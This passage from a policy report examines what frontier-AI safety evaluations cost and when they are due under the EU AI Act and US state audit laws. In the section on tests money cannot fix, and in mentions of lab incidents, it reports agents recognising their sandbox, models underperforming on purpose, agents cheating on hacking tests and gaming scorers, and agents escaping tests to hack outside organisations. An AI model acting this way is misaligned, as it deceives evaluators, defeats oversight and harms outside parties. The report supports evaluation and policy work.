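Several inputs come from the measured cases. Setting up each benchmark takes one person-week. In the low case, the evaluator makes three passes per benchmark at $700 each. In the high case, it makes eight passes at $2,270 each, the highest cost in the June 2026 figures. It also makes 12 runs on the new network at $429 each. Building the network takes five months, the time Zero Energy took, and the human study uses RE-Bench's 568 hours.

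The other inputs are assumptions. Four people build the network, each working 160 hours a month. Transcript review takes 40 hours in the low case and 400 in the high case. Running the tests and writing the report take 160 hours in the low case and 960 in the high case. The amounts for computers and security are guesses because there are no published prices to base them on.

Model use, the cost that researchers publish most often, makes up only 8% of the low total and 5% of the high one. In the high case, halving the price of tokens would save $30,000, while using the new network and the human results for ten models instead of one would save about $679,000 per model, reducing the cost of each assessment to $531,000. This favours a shared public test over separate tests built by each firm, although a widely used test is more likely to leak.

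Higher token limits could raise these costs. If agents needed and used ten times as many tokens on the three benchmarks, the cost of model use in the high case would rise to $550,000, about a third of the new total of $1.7 million.

The low case takes about three weeks, with one week of setup and two of testing and writing. The high case takes about six and a half months for the first model and six weeks for each later one that uses the same network. An average of the two would fit neither case, so anyone preparing an impact assessment should first determine how many models need a new test and how many can use an old one.

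### Tests that more money cannot fix

An affordable evaluation may still not work if the model recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the outside world. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

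A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately hide an ability. Repeating the test would not solve this, because it would only measure the misleading behaviour more precisely. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting hidden abilities in an exercise where some models underperformed on purpose. Making a test environment more realistic may also help, but it adds to the cost of building the test and can make a model's escape from it more harmful.

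Agents also cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Some of the agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested searched for the benchmark online instead of doing the task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) recounts that agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in developed a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their answers. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could mistake successful cheating for hacking skill, or miss that the cheating was the more important finding.

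Other tests have faulty tasks. In the original version of TAU-bench Airline, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. According to the LessWrong discussion, the investigators in the Hugging Face case estimated that agents could not complete 30–40% of the hacking tasks in the intended way. Checking every task before the first run would take staff time but could prevent an evaluator from paying for eight repeats of an impossible task.

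A test can also become too easy to provide new information. Zero Energy shows that two models can break into a well-defended network, but it can no longer show whether the next model is better at finding a way in. Evaluators can still compare the time and money each model needs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test with more room to measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the test's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the highest category.

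## The cost of testing general-purpose models under EU law

The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run evaluations like the cyberattack assessment budgeted above. A 2023 forecast for an earlier draft of the Act put the cost at no more than 1.34% of a developer's investment in the model. With updated inputs, the estimated cost for a large model more than triples, to about €4.7 million in the first year, which is still a small share of the investment. Concerns about delays, a shortage of specialists and the position of smaller developers are harder to dismiss.

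### What developers have to do

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the law does not specify which tests would provide meaningful evidence.

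The voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 supplies much of the missing detail. Under the text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, every signatory must assess four risks before releasing a model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. The signatory then sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

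The Code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing power and staff, and access to a version of the model with few safeguards. For most risks and methods, the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it underperforms on purpose.

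Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The reference can be a model that has completed the full process or one that was on the market before the Code appeared. A developer can therefore rely on an older model that was never assessed under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

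Testing continues after release. Before releasing a material change to a model, the developer has to complete a risk assessment and update its report accordingly. It must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, a model hasn't changed. After a serious incident, the developer has two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. The limit for a cyberattack involving its model, for instance, is five days. The final report, with an analysis of the cause, is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

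### When the duties apply

The duties began on 2 August 2025, weeks after the Code appeared, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that these developers need not retrain an old model if that is impossible, but must disclose and justify such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay for high-risk systems does not directly affect the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

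During the grace period, the AI Office discussed compliance with developers informally, and it still prefers this to formal action, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can now also demand information, require safety measures or order a model off the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that rules on how the Commission itself evaluates models, including how it appoints independent experts, took effect on 10 August 2026. A developer may therefore have to support a further set of tests.

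Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

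Unlike the high-risk dates, these dates held. The duties cover few companies, and the Code gave them something to follow while harmonised standards were missing. But as with REACH, meeting the date does not prove that the work was good. Five months after the duties began, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often had limited access, information and time.

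### The 2023 forecast

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's stricter draft of the rules for general-purpose models. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, published the analysis during the final negotiations and used it to argue for stronger requirements.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
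|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €508,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €457 million | €1,993 million |
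| Cost as share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that a developer would add five staff for three months to internally evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Three would earn €200,000 a year and two would earn €424,906, the highest advertised salary it found for this kind of work. Each tenfold rise in training compute would lengthen the work by a third, to 5.3 months at 10²⁶ FLOP.

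The Future Society estimated that a basic outside evaluation would last one month and cost about €92,000. This covers ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day (about €27,600), the developer's own staff helping the experts (€34,400) and a flat fee (€30,000). The Future Society then allowed for developers having to repeat failed evaluations. For the smallest model, it assumed a 10% chance of failure, which raises the cost to about €101,000 (€92,000 × 1.1). For the largest model, it assumed a three-month evaluation and a 90% chance of failure.

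The highest percentage, 1.34%, is for a model trained with a tenth of the computing power at which the final Act presumes systemic risk. For models at or above that threshold, the forecast ranges from 0.07% to 0.42%.

### Testing the assumptions

The Future Society assumed generous salaries and counted the five staff as additions to the safety testers that developers already employed. But it budgeted nothing for model use and probably too little time for building tests. The earlier budget allowed 20 person-months to build a network like AISI's Zero Energy, which covers only one of the four risks. The forecast for a 10²⁶ FLOP model was 27 person-months in total, so building that network would take about three-quarters of it.

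Little evidence supports the assumption that testing time rises by a third with each tenfold increase in computing. The Future Society called it consistent with observed practice but gave no data. How long an evaluation takes depends more on whether a suitable test exists. AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy once the network was ready. Better training methods can also make a model more capable without more computing, and the formula would then give testers no extra time.

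The forecast's daily rate for outside evaluation looks high, but its number of days looks low. The rate of $3,000 per eight-hour day is $375 an hour, nearly twice the $200 used in the earlier budget. But the forecast allows ten expert-days per month of evaluation. Two experts working for the Code's 20 business days would use 40 expert-days, raising the fee from €27,600 to about €110,000. The Future Society based its flat fee on assessments in other industries, such as €4,500 for low-voltage equipment and €55,000 for construction products. Assessors in those industries can usually follow an established procedure, while AI evaluators often have to design their own.

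Most of the €360,000 for documentation and quality management comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The €330,000 for quality management matches the top of the range in Renda and colleagues' study. The Future Society charged the whole amount to one model, but a developer that released four models a year could spread it across them at €90,000 each. The forecast leaves out the €71,400 yearly running cost from Renda and colleagues' study, along with the cost of incident reports and regular updates. It also excludes the security measures in the Code, which must withstand a team of about ten professionals with up to €1 million to spend. Developers already have strong reasons to protect their models from theft, so only part of the security cost is due to the law.

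The most influential assumption concerns the denominator, the amount invested in one model. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, on the grounds that leading developers often have to buy their own. For GPT-4, this came to €413 million, covering 25,000 chips at $12,500 each plus networking and other equipment. But a developer can use the same chips to train later models and to serve customers. The full price helps to show whether a company that can afford the hardware can also afford the testing. To calculate how much testing adds to the cost of one model, an analyst should count only the share of the hardware that the model uses up.

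### One case recomputed

The earlier budget for one cyberattack assessment was $1,210,000 in the high case and $75,000 in the low case. If outside evaluators need the high-case amount for cyberattacks and the low-case amount for each of the Code's other three risks, assessing the 10²⁶ FLOP model against all four would cost $1,435,000. That is about €1,320,000 at €0.92 to the dollar, close to the rate The Future Society used.

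The developer has the five staff assumed in the forecast, who also help the outside evaluators. It spends $60,000 on model use for each risk, or €221,000 in total. It also updates the model twice in the first year. For each update, evaluators rerun the existing tests without rebuilding them. Each update costs €1,081,000: €538,000 for the outside work, €221,000 for internal model use and €322,000 for half the original staff time.

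| Item | Forecast | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation staff | €644,000 | €644,000 |
| Model use in internal tests | €0 | €221,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €410,000 | €1,320,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Two updates | €0 | €2,162,000 |
| Total | €1.41 million | €4.71 million |

The recomputed compliance cost is 3.3 times the forecast and equals 0.24% of the €1,993 million investment. If the hardware lasts four years and the developer uses it for this model for three months, the model's share of the €1,942 million hardware cost is one-sixteenth, or €121 million. Adding The Future Society's figures for staff (€41 million) and energy (€9 million) brings the total investment to €171 million, of which the compliance cost is 2.7%. Changing how the hardware is counted therefore affects this percentage more than all the changes to the testing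 costs combined.

The 2.7% is probably too high for a leading developer today. The staff figure is half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll, and if staff cost ten times as much, the share would fall to 0.9%. Some of the testing should also be counted in the baseline, because developers have let AISI and METR examine their models without this law requiring it.

The low-case prices may be too low, however, because they assume existing benchmarks are good enough for three of the risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared existing benchmark questions with the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code and, according to Emmerson's group, found substantial gaps. If evaluators had to build a test for a second risk at the high-case price, the total would rise by about €1 million before any updates.

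### What a small percentage leaves out

A delayed release can cost far more than the tests. Suppose a model would earn €1 billion a year and testing delays it by 20 of the year's 260 business days. If customers buy from a competitor instead of waiting, the developer loses €77 million in sales, about 16 times the recomputed cost. That loss also exceeds the maximum fine, which is €30 million on a turnover of €1 billion, although the AI Office could also order the model off the market.

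The true loss is usually smaller because developers can test while they prepare for launch, some customers will wait, and testing that would have happened anyway belongs in the baseline. The Code also lets a developer acting in good faith send its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version, which saves time on paperwork but does not shorten the tests.

Frequent updates increase both the cost and the delay. If the developer made six material changes in a year instead of two, its total cost would rise from €4.7 million to about €9 million. Six rounds of 20 business days would also take up nearly half the working year. The Code reduces this burden by letting developers reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. It also gives them a reason to describe a change as minor, and the AI Office can check whether it is only if it has enough technical staff.

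Specialists are scarce on both sides. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people at the AI Office work on AI safety. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit, and Lawfare cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The demand for outside evaluators depends on how many models the law covers. The drafters assumed only 5–15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. If 15 developers each needed four assessments a year, and each assessment took two specialists 20 days per risk, the work would occupy about 44 people full-time. But the drafters warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Assessing 200 models once a year would take about 145 people.

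A shortage of evaluators would affect AI developers differently than it affected medical device makers, who cannot get a certificate without a notified body. A developer that fails to find an outside evaluator can still release its model, though it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This prevents a long queue, but the public may get less independent testing even if deadlines stay the same. Developers could also benefit from offering terms that few evaluators would accept.

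Smaller developers have less revenue and investment to cover these costs. For example, a company with a 10²⁵ FLOP model and €10 million in staff costs would spend about €23 million on development, counting one-sixteenth of the hardware. The same tests and two updates would cost €4.4 million, or 19% of the development cost.

The Code lets small and medium-sized developers submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. The exemption for similarly safe models may help them more, because it removes the need for outside evaluators. A company can use another developer's model as the reference, but only if it has enough information to assess that model fully, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), which mostly rules out closed models.

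### Industry objections

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His criticism has some merit, since Article 55 mentions neither 20 business days nor mandatory outside evaluators. The Code is voluntary, but refusing to sign may not save much. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that do not follow the Code may get more requests for information and model access.

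Critics often say that AI regulation will slow innovation and make European companies less competitive. The Future Society answered that its percentages were negligible and recommended stricter binding rules for models from 10²⁴ FLOP upwards. Its figures support that answer for the largest developers, whose testing costs remain modest even after the recomputation, but support it less well near 10²⁴ FLOP. Even there, the forecast assumes staff costs of €41 million, two-thirds of the total investment. A developer with a much smaller payroll would face a percentage much higher than 1.34%.

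The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only a small number of developers, but the chapter's drafters also worried that the law would cover too many companies. They urged the Commission to raise the computing threshold, let developers contest their classification quickly, or make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most capable models. Narrowing the scope this way would lower the total cost and free specialists to work on the most dangerous models, without reducing testing of frontier models.

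According to Constantin, lawyers have also argued that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not require a developer to pay for secure containment during early tests, although signatories have promised to manage risks throughout development. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may settle the question, since both concern agents that escaped during testing.

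### Whether a costly test is proportionate

EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain how this could apply to AI testing. The lead authors work at the AI Office and wrote in a personal capacity, with co-authors from the research organisation RAND and several groups that evaluate models. A required evaluation must pass three tests:

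- **Suitable:** it provides a minimum amount of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, able to detect changes in ability, relevant to the risk and scientifically sound.
- **Necessary:** no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, staff time, computing and interference with the developer's business.
- **Balanced:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the information, given the model's risk and the developer's size.

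Mougan and colleagues compare three sets of hacking tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap because the model is given the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous, but success is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym uses more flaws, which makes the results more reliable, and appears to cost the most. A regulator could begin with the cheap test and require the others only if the results suggest a higher risk. Mougan and colleagues describe the costs without giving prices, so their comparison can't be used to work out how much more a developer would pay at each step.

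The high-case cyberattack assessment from the earlier budget, which costs $1.21 million (€1.1 million) and includes a new simulated network, can fill this gap. It is probably suitable at first, because a realistic network tests a whole attack, but it would no longer be once models always succeeded, as they already do on Zero Energy.

Whether the network is necessary depends on how the model performs on three existing benchmarks. If it clearly fails them, the low-case assessment supports the same conclusion for $75,000, 6% of the price. If it does well, the network is necessary because the benchmarks cannot show whether the model could carry out a complete attack. Unless a shared test was likely to leak, a regulator would also struggle to show that each developer needs to build its own network, because sharing one, as discussed earlier, would more than halve the price of each assessment.

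The balance depends partly on who pays. The assessment costs 0.06% of the investment in the 10²⁶ FLOP model, but 4.9% of the €23 million that the smaller company spent. However, a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's if it has the same abilities. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle, which is also binding in EU law, weighs considerably in favour of testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk. Public funding or a shared network would therefore be better than an exemption for a small developer whose model passes the cheap tests.

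Testing in stages also saves money across the industry. If every model takes the $75,000 assessment and one in five goes on to the $1.21 million one, the average cost is $317,000 per model. But the cheaper assessment may miss a capable model, for example if the model hides its abilities or the evaluator combines the results badly. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks covering the Code's four risks. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted each model's worst response to an item instead of its average. A model could therefore need the more expensive assessment if scored on its worst responses, but not if scored on its average.

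## Dates for outside audits of frontier models in the United States

No US federal law requires developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028 but leaves developers to find their own auditors. California is setting up a system to vet auditors but does not require audits of frontier models. Six companies have told the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their own minimum safety standards are due.

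### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All three states require such a developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. In it, the developer explains, for example, how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does next.

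Legislators added an outside audit requirement to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The requirement would have given auditors access to any materials they reasonably needed and sent their results to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The first version of New York's bill included a similar requirement, which met fierce opposition and was also removed. Both laws now only require developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

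New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 would have taken effect after 90 days, in March 2026. An amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, delayed the start by about nine months. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, about a week after the original start date, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the Act, developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and share the cost of administering the law.

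Illinois kept the outside audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days to hire an auditor. For example, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 qualifies on 1 January 2029 and needs an auditor by 1 April.

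The Illinois auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether a senior person has the authority to enforce the framework. The report must explain any material deviations, describe the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. A developer that fails to get audited faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

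This audit checks compliance and does not test the model. If a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test before every release, the auditor has to find out whether it did, but does not have to repeat the test.

### California's auditors without an audit duty

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). One of them, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The bill's text (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 813*) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and the criteria for judging applicants, but sets no date for approving them. It also states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

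An earlier version of the law would have set up a seven-member commission by July 2027 to write two levels of standards for AI audits, one for legal compliance and one for best practice. The final law has no commission, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. By 2028 California should therefore have decided who is competent to audit, but it may still lack a standard for what a good audit includes.

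Approval will take more time. If the agency publishes its criteria on the last permitted day and needs six months to assess the first applicants, the first approvals will come in July 2028. If the assessment takes 842 days, as long as EU countries needed to designate notified bodies for medical devices, the first approvals will come in April 2030.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Earlier versions set both dates two years sooner. If the agency opened the registry on the deadline, nobody could lawfully offer these audits until it had processed the first registrations. Opening the registry six months before the ban would avoid this gap.

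Legislators also relaxed the rules on auditors' independence. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking a job with the company during the audit, and from auditing any company if a financial or employment tie could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. The change probably increases the supply of auditors, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, but it also makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient with a future employer.

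The state's cost estimate covers the registry, not the audits. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the July 2025 version of the bill. If fees had to cover the full cost, each auditor would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year if there were 500 of them, but $250,000 to $500,000 if there were only 20. A fee that high would drive out small evaluation groups, and the field has few of them. The estimate also lists the state's general fund as a funding source, so taxpayers might cover part of the cost.

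No frontier developer has to buy an audit, so there is no obvious reason to invest in becoming a frontier auditor in California. SB 813 offers one incentive. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Auditors will also find customers through a separate law on companion chatbots, signed the day after the two auditor bills. That law requires independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But checking whether a chatbot is safe for children takes different skills from checking whether a developer can contain a model that hacks.

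### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that had four commitments and no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The accord remains voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit.

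| Date | Accord | States |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Companies hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | |
| 1 January 2027 | | New York's Act applies; Illinois developers begin filing disclosure statements |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls are in place; an independent board committee aims to have met to review compliance | |
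| 1 January 2028 | | Illinois requires frameworks and annual audits; California's criteria for verification organisations are due |
| 1 January 2029 | | California's registry is due and its ban on unregistered auditors begins |

The companies will therefore hire auditors before they have to adopt the standards the auditors would check. The standards and the board committee's meeting are both due on 31 January, so the committee could meet before the standards have been in force for a day. A company could sign a contract in December, schedule the audit for 2028, and still meet every published date.

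The state dates are not much better aligned. Illinois requires developers to find competent auditors on the same day that California's description of a competent auditor is due, and California's registry may not open for another year. An audit done only for Illinois would probably fall outside California's ban, because SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the controls needed to comply with state law, which presumably means California's. However, SB 53 and the Illinois Act require very similar frameworks, and a developer that wanted one audit to cover both would need a registered auditor from 2029.

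If the first Illinois audits take until December 2028, the public will see redacted reports by the end of January 2029, more than two years after the six companies were due to hire their auditors. The accord could be the main source of outside audits of American developers until then, unless the companies keep the results private.

### What an auditor hired in four weeks can check

The companies had 28 days between the announcement and the hiring deadline. That is enough time to sign a contract with an evaluator they already work with, but they would struggle to compare several candidates, look into their conflicts of interest and negotiate access to unreleased models. The short deadline therefore favours evaluators the companies already know, even though an evaluator that depends on a developer for access or income has a reason to avoid offending it.

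Once hired, the auditor can take as long as the company allows. The board meetings planned for January are the closest thing to a first deadline. An auditor who starts on Monday 4 January has 20 weekdays before the end of the month, which is how long the EU's Code of Practice suggests testing should take for most risks.

In 20 days, an auditor can mostly check documents. The auditor can confirm that the new safety team exists, find out whom it reports to, and compare the tests promised in the company's published framework with the records of tests it ran. The auditor can also rerun existing benchmarks, as in the low-cost cyberattack assessment budgeted earlier, but does not have time to build a new simulated network.

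Investigating an incident in January would be harder and could cost far more. METR used about $400,000 of model credits in its work on the Hugging Face break-in.

An auditor cannot judge whether new controls work until there is a record of people using them. Suppose a company's standards require a safety review before each release, and it releases a model every six weeks after the end of January. The auditor would have one review to examine by the end of March and four by the end of July. Even four would be weak evidence, because if staff skipped the review one time in five, there would still be a 41% chance that all four had taken place.

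In January, the auditor could more usefully criticise the standards before the company adopts them. It could point out, for example, that a rule requiring "adequate" containment doesn't specify anything to measure. But an auditor that helps to write the standards will later be checking the results of its own advice. A company that can find two auditors could avoid this by hiring one to comment on the standards and the other to audit compliance.

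### The case for waiting

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, likewise say that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist".

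If audits start too soon, they may reassure people without good reason. With no agreed procedure, one auditor might accept a company's summary of a biological weapons test while another demanded the raw results, and both could report substantial compliance. Companies could also choose the less demanding auditor. Weak practices from the first round could then become standard, and correcting them would be harder than avoiding them.

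Anthropic once held a version of this view. In 2024 it said that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The company wanted to try out a testing system first and learn from it.

Another option is to begin with disclosure alone, as New York and California did. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Published frameworks let outsiders compare what companies promise, and regulators can later turn the better promises into standards for auditors. The drawback is that outsiders don't know whether a company keeps its promises until someone checks.

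The trade groups' argument would be stronger if they had supported a way to create the missing auditors, but they made it while opposing a bill that would have registered auditors and set rules for their conduct. The California Chamber of Commerce then opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it. The Chamber reasonably argued that seven commissioners could not master AI in medicine, finance and every other field, and said that established bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years to write standards. But if frontier audits have to wait for a process like that, they may not start for many years, and the standards could describe models that developers have already retired.

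TechNet, a trade association, warns that developers could face conflicting ideas of best practice across states, since Ohio and Connecticut are developing their own systems for auditing AI. SB 813 addresses part of this problem by requiring the agency to follow existing audit standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable, but a federal licence would address more of it.

### The case for starting now

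Anthropic had changed its position by June 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the risks had arrived and that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, with the power to block a release. The company's accompanying proposal would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The company also asks governments to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help fund them, but the requirement would apply even if governments had not yet taken any of these steps.

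OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The law exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit, which makes it less plausible that the two companies supported it to hurt smaller rivals. A likelier reason is that the auditor mostly checks a company against a framework that the company wrote. This makes the audit easier to begin, but it also makes the audit easier to pass for developers that promise less.

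The strongest reason to set a date first is that it creates demand for audits. An accounting firm has little reason to hire AI safety specialists for audits that nobody has to buy. Illinois gave developers and auditors almost 18 months from the law's signing to prepare for its audit requirement, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use the time for a trial audit. California's approach could produce criteria and a registry but few frontier auditors to list in it, unless the Illinois requirement creates enough demand for them.

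The audits would also require few people. Suppose ten developers meet the Illinois threshold, and each audit takes six people three months. The work would occupy 15 people full-time, compared with about 1,800 for the first round of California's cybersecurity audits. At $200 an hour, each audit would cost about $576,000, which is less than 0.12% of revenue for any company above the threshold. All ten would cost about $5.8 million a year, within the range California expected to spend running its registry. Even if these assumptions are too low by a factor of three, a queue like the one for notified bodies seems unlikely in Illinois. It could still be difficult to find 15 people who understand frontier models and have no close ties to the developers.

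A federal licensing requirement could bring the bottleneck back. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large developers to retain a licensed verification organisation twice a year. On the same assumptions, twice-yearly audits would need 30 people instead of 15. The number of licences matters more, because a developer could not comply until the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had licensed at least one organisation, even if many competent auditors were available. Such a law would need either a start date tied to the first few licences or a temporary permit for established evaluators.

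In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, and treat SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

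Governments can avoid part of this dilemma by starting with the audits that are already possible. Ordinary auditing standards cover how to collect evidence, document it and stay independent, which is enough to establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether anyone overruled the results. Judging whether the tests were good also takes specialists and agreed methods. Illinois's 2028 date is reasonable for checking whether companies kept their promises, and the state could add a review of test quality once auditors have a few years of reports to compare. California could help by publishing its criteria in mid-2027, which would give Illinois developers six months to use them in choosing an auditor.

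## How cost estimates and deadlines can be revised

Governments can correct a cost forecast after a rule takes effect through methods such as scheduled renewals, planned reviews and small trials. These seldom produce a better estimate unless someone has collected data on actual costs. For AI evaluations, a regulator could collect that data from the first year of testing and use it to revise the estimate and the deadline.

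### Renewing an estimate every three years

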